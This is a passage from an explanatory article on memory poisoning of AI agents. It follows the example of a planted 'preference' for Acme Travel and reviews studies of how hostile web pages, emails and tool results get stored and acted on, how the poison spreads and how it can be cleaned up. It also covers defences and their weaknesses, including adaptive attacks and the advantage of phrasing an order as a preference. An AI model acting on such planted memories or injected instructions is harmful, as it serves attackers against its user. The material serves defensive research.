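- false facts that look worth saving;
- invented records of past successes;
- harmful steps in saved procedures.

If the page merely stated E5, it would be a false fact, and a filter would find nothing suspicious in such a claim. Saved procedures can do more damage because the agent carries them out. Some agents also refine their procedures after each use and treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a planted step becomes more established.

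Dash and colleagues attacked two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and an average of 50.5% of attempts left the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it in memory. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack. They excluded memories shared by several users, so this average does not cover attacks like MINJA.

### From a stored entry to a changed action

A stored entry does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these stages separately. They paired realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories about the user. 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personality, and 200 were meant to change what an agent does with its tools. The attack used one reusable template, which they had refined by trial and error.

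The first two columns of figures show how often models that manage their own memory stored the false entry. For the last column, the researchers planted memories in the store themselves, then opened a new session with a request on a related topic.

| Model | Stored, preferences and beliefs | Stored, tool use | Acted on after retrieval, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
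| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The last column overstates the overall risk because it excludes attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Across all three stages combined, the attack changed behaviour in 41% to 74% of conversations on related topics and in 3% to 66% of related tool tasks, depending on the model. The figure for unrelated requests was at most 5%. E5 would therefore rarely affect requests unrelated to travel, but the attacker only needs it to affect travel.

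Claude's users are still at risk despite its low rate. The researchers took attacks that had already worked and tried them on the companies' public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Since the team chose successful attacks, this shows that the products are vulnerable but not how often an average attack succeeds. The software around the model also affects how often it stores false memories. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Anthropic or Google does.

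### How one entry becomes several

Yang and colleagues tracked planted text over many sessions. They added it to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks and let the memory system store a record of each. The table covers 93 task sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna, using attack texts that they had tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks with poison in the prompt | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Poisoned prompts that contained later copies |
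|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 72.2% | 46.3% | 53.5% |
| A-Mem | 93.4% | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 29.8% | 52.3% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 21.0% | 46.1% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 9.3% | 37.3% |

The copies arise because the agent records what it does. If it books a trip through Acme Travel because of E5, the record of that booking becomes another entry in favour of Acme Travel and makes the choice look like an established habit. Deleting E5 would leave the booking record in place.

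Graphiti stored the attack text almost every time, but its search returns extracted relations instead of the original messages. In one run that the researchers inspected, the exact text was in the store but not in the search results. An agent with an append-only log can thus keep hostile text for investigators without much risk if its search can't reach that text.

False memories also have less effect when the agent's memory is large. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and gave the agent tasks from several domains, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, the agent still carried out the attack at least once in 45% of the sequences. A long-running agent handles many tasks, so even a low success rate per task can be enough for the attacker.

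### Returning to day 7 or withdrawing the web page

Suppose that on day 12 Alice's agent uses E5 to write the note "Book Alice's trips through Acme Travel," and on day 25 she notices that every trip goes through Acme Travel. The log shows that E5 came from a web page on day 8, so the operator can rule out that Alice said it. But the log still contains the text, and if the agent's search covers the log, E5 can return to the prompt the next time she plans a trip. To prevent this, the operator has to exclude E5 from searches, summaries and any later extraction.

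| Recovery method | What it removes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete E5 | E5 | the note from day 12 remains |
| Restore the state at the end of day 7 | E5 and the note | the agent loses E6 and E7 |
| Withdraw the page and everything derived from it | E5 and the note | the agent misses any derived memory without recorded lineage |

Restoring the day 7 backup is simple and requires no lineage. But the agent would forget that Alice moved to Lille and that she isn't a vegetarian, so it would again suggest vegetarian restaurants in Lyon. If she had asked it after day 7 to erase her door code, restoring the backup could also bring back the code.

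An append-only log makes this method less drastic because it keeps E6 and E7, so the software can apply them again. This is safe for messages from Alice, but a summary from day 15 may combine her words with the attacker's. The operator also needs to know when the attack began. If the attacker spread a claim over several pages, the state at the end of day 7 might already contain part of it.

Withdrawing everything derived from the page leaves E6 and E7 in place. But like the cascading repairs described earlier, the withdrawal stops wherever a link is missing. A summary that mentions both Alice's move and Acme Travel has to be rebuilt from its other sources.

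Deleting every false memory may not be enough for the agent to answer correctly. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent with three false memories about a button's label: the original observation, a fact derived from it and a short answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still failed to give the correct label. The paper's method traced the dependencies back, replayed the affected steps and wrote a corrected version of each memory. This is a single case, but it shows that when a false memory has displaced a true one, the agent has to recover the truth. E5 displaced no true memory, because Alice has no favourite travel agency, so it doesn't need to be replaced.

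### How well clean-up works

Munirathinam tested seven ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 planted entries. His score rewards a procedure for removing poison without destroying the rest:

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

ER is the share of poison removed, UR measures how much useful memory remains, and RR measures how well the store resists the poison's return. Doing nothing scores zero because ER is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because UR is zero. Removing 80% of the poison, without losing useful memory or letting the poison return, would score 0.89.

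The best procedure removed every entry from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. A set of detectors that examined only the text scored 0.036, because they look for known attack patterns and leaked secrets, not plausible false statements. Knowing where entries came from was therefore far more useful for recovery than analyzing their wording. The benchmark is small and was made by the recovery tool's developer, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the gap.

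Wiping the memory was the only automatic procedure that removed poison from inside otherwise legitimate entries. Suppose Alice forwards a real hotel confirmation to which someone has added a sentence about Acme Travel. The source is Alice, and withdrawing the entry would also lose her hotel booking. Munirathinam's tool hides suspicious entries of this kind until a person reviews them.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious content persists in agents' memories and whether the agents can remove it. The study ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The malicious content remained in memory in 84.2% of all cases and led to a harmful result in 50.3%. Each repair test started from the poisoned memory and gave the agent the same neutrally worded task. The agent removed the malicious content and kept all the required legitimate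 memories in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Replacing the agent's built-in memory with another system changed this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes DREAM, a system for repairing memory when poison is mixed with useful knowledge. DREAM gradually weakens suspicious memories and strengthens harmless ones. This should leave time to correct a false alarm, but the agent could act on E5 again before the entry fades. Hiding the entry at once is safer for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

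### Screening memories and what it costs

Blocking the entry on day 8 would make the repair unnecessary. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten language models. Some attacks used a single false entry. Others split a claim into several statements that look harmless separately, or planted an entry that takes effect only in a certain situation, such as when the agent writes a monthly report. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer, and how often it answered correctly without an attack.

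| Defence | Single entry | Split claim | Dormant entry | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Ranking search results by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Combination of defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

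The combination of source ranking, checks before storage and a filter for unusual entries lowered accuracy by less than one point. The perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, lowered accuracy by 33 points and stopped very little, although a version adapted to the task did much better.

Source ranking helped mainly against split claims, probably because the attack fails if any piece is missing from the prompt. Checks before storage, by contrast, stop most single false entries but miss more of the split and dormant ones, which look harmless when they arrive.

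AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, asks a language model to rate each candidate memory and then applies fixed formulas. Its middle setting computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

where u is the memory's expected usefulness, r its reliability, t the risk of its type and o a score for its origin. The software stores the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. A preference has t = 0.5 and an untrusted sender has o = 0.2, so E5 would get V = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and pass the risk test. With reliability at 0, it would still enter the memory if the model rated it essential (U = 0.6), but not if the model rated it moderately useful (U = 0.3). The same claim written as an instruction has t = 1 and V = 0.8, so the software would reject it. An attacker therefore gains by phrasing an order as a preference. In the tests, this setting still admitted at least 70% of the attacks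 with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A stricter setting uses seven criteria and a second model that looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. The researchers combined it with another check when memories are retrieved. Without a defence, five memory systems stored about 98% of the planted texts, and about 60% changed the agent's behaviour. With both checks, the attacks' average success rate fell below 12% with three of the four models and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. For A-Mem, the system they examined most closely, answer scores typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

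These attackers did not know about the defence, but Pulipaka and colleagues tested some who did. For Kimi K2.6, carefully optimised instructions to ignore memory requests in documents cut the storage rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions. Claude and Gemini stayed at zero with the same defence. A low success rate for a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

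### MemLineage: using a memory without acting on it

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, let the agent keep untrusted memories but restrict what it may do because of them. Every entry has a digital signature, a place in a Merkle log and a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A signature alone can't protect Alice, because the agent itself wrote and signed the note from day 12. MemLineage therefore gives each derived memory c the level of its least trusted important source:

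trust(c) = max trust(p), taken over all sources p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) estimates how strongly source p influenced memory c, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the note from day 12 depends on E5 with a weight of 0.9. Because 0.9 is above the threshold, the note takes E5's level, which is 3. The agent may still tell Alice that Acme Travel exists, but the software blocks it from paying Acme Travel on the basis of the note. The software can also ask Alice, retry without the note, or replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted source.

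In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. The scripts fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, so these tests confirm the mechanism but don't measure how often it would work in practice. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

The system allowed all four kinds of legitimate task in the scripted tests, while a cruder defence that withheld every memory blocked all four. In 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information, a rule that blocked all action whenever the prompt contained anything untrusted completed none. Checking each value separately, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, completed nine and kept the attacker's values out of all 13.

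MemLineage fails when it underestimates or misses a link. Suppose the agent summarises E5, then keeps summarising the result, and E5's estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further step. At the fifth step it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22, below the threshold of 0.3. If the software finds no other important source, it treats the latest summary as trusted. The same happens if the agent doesn't record the source. A stricter mode refuses sensitive actions based on any memory without recorded sources, but it would also block a reminder directly from Alice until she confirmed it.

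### False corrections

E5 adds a belief, but an attacker can also make an agent give up a true one. An agent that follows the Success postulate drops whatever the newest message contradicts. In an example from Torres and colleagues, an email falsely reports that a coworker has a new address. The agent updates its contacts and later sends the user's message to the attacker. An email could similarly claim that Alice has moved from Lille to Marseille. This false correction would have the same form as E6, which is true. With an append-only log, the operator can restore the belief that she lives in Lille by withdrawing the false entry, but only once someone notices the mistake.

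Ranking sources prevents many false corrections. If a stranger's email can't override what Alice said, the agent still believes she lives in Lille. LEDGER's ranking works this way, but it would still accept E5 because E5 overrides nothing. A ranking also fails if the software credits a claim to the wrong source, as when Alice forwards a document that someone else wrote. Trusted sources can be hostile too. The attackers in the study by Torres and colleagues include employees and contractors, and AM-Sentry's strictest setting gives internal contacts a trust score of 0.8 out of 1.

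Ranking sources the same way for every subject can also make an agent reject true information. If an airline changes a departure time, its message should override what Alice told the agent last week, but the airline shouldn't be able to change her dietary preferences. MemLineage addresses this with rules that specify which sources may supply each value in a sensitive action.

Agreement between independent sources provides some protection when no single source can be fully trusted. Munirathinam simulated an agent that searches three memory stores, one of which the attacker controls. When the software combined the results by their rank in each list, the two uncompromised stores outweighed the third, and the search returned all the right entries. When it used the highest score from any store, 80% of the returned entries were the attacker's. Combining by rank stops working once the attacker controls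 half the stores. It also requires the sources to be independent, and ten web pages that copy one another count as only one source.

### Who may delete an entry?

An attacker who can delete entries could remove E5 after the agent has acted on it, and investigators would find bookings with Acme Travel but no record of why the agent made them. Deletion can also change what the agent believes. If someone deletes E7, which withdrew the claim that Alice is vegetarian, replaying the log makes E2 active again. If someone deletes E6, the agent will believe she lives in Lyon.

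MemLineage makes deletions visible. The host adds a signed tombstone that names the deleted entry and gives a reason, and the original entry's hash stays in the log. Investigators also need a protected copy of the text, because they can't recover it from the hash.

An agent should not be allowed to delete memories permanently, because the text it reads can influence what it does. In June 2026, according to a news report that Torres and colleagues cite, hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting them access. Munirathinam's memorywire can hold deletions until a person approves them. By default, a deletion only hides the entry, so an operator can restore it. Memorywire also offers permanent deletion for legal requests. An optional feature approves requests automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision often enough. This saves work, but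 an attacker could exploit it with requests that look routine.

*MutMem* (2026) describes a stricter separation. The system's only destructive operation runs offline, and neither the server nor the agent's tools can call it. It requires a verified master account and an exact confirmation typed by a person, and it leaves a signed receipt. The receipt lists the numbers and types of deleted items instead of hashes of their content, so nobody can use it to test guesses about a short secret. But the operation deletes the entire database, so an operator with no other way to erase data would have to destroy Alice's whole memory to remove her door code.

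Requiring separate permission to delete entries also doesn't prevent false corrections, because an attacker who can add an entry can supersede a true belief without deleting it. Adding an entry that supersedes or withdraws another therefore needs its own permission. For example, a web page might be allowed to add a restaurant's opening hours but not to withdraw anything Alice said.

The people who approve deletions can also be deceived. An attacker could pose as Alice and ask the company to erase E5 and the bookings that followed. The company can immediately hide those entries from the agent, then check who is asking during the month that the GDPR normally allows for a response.
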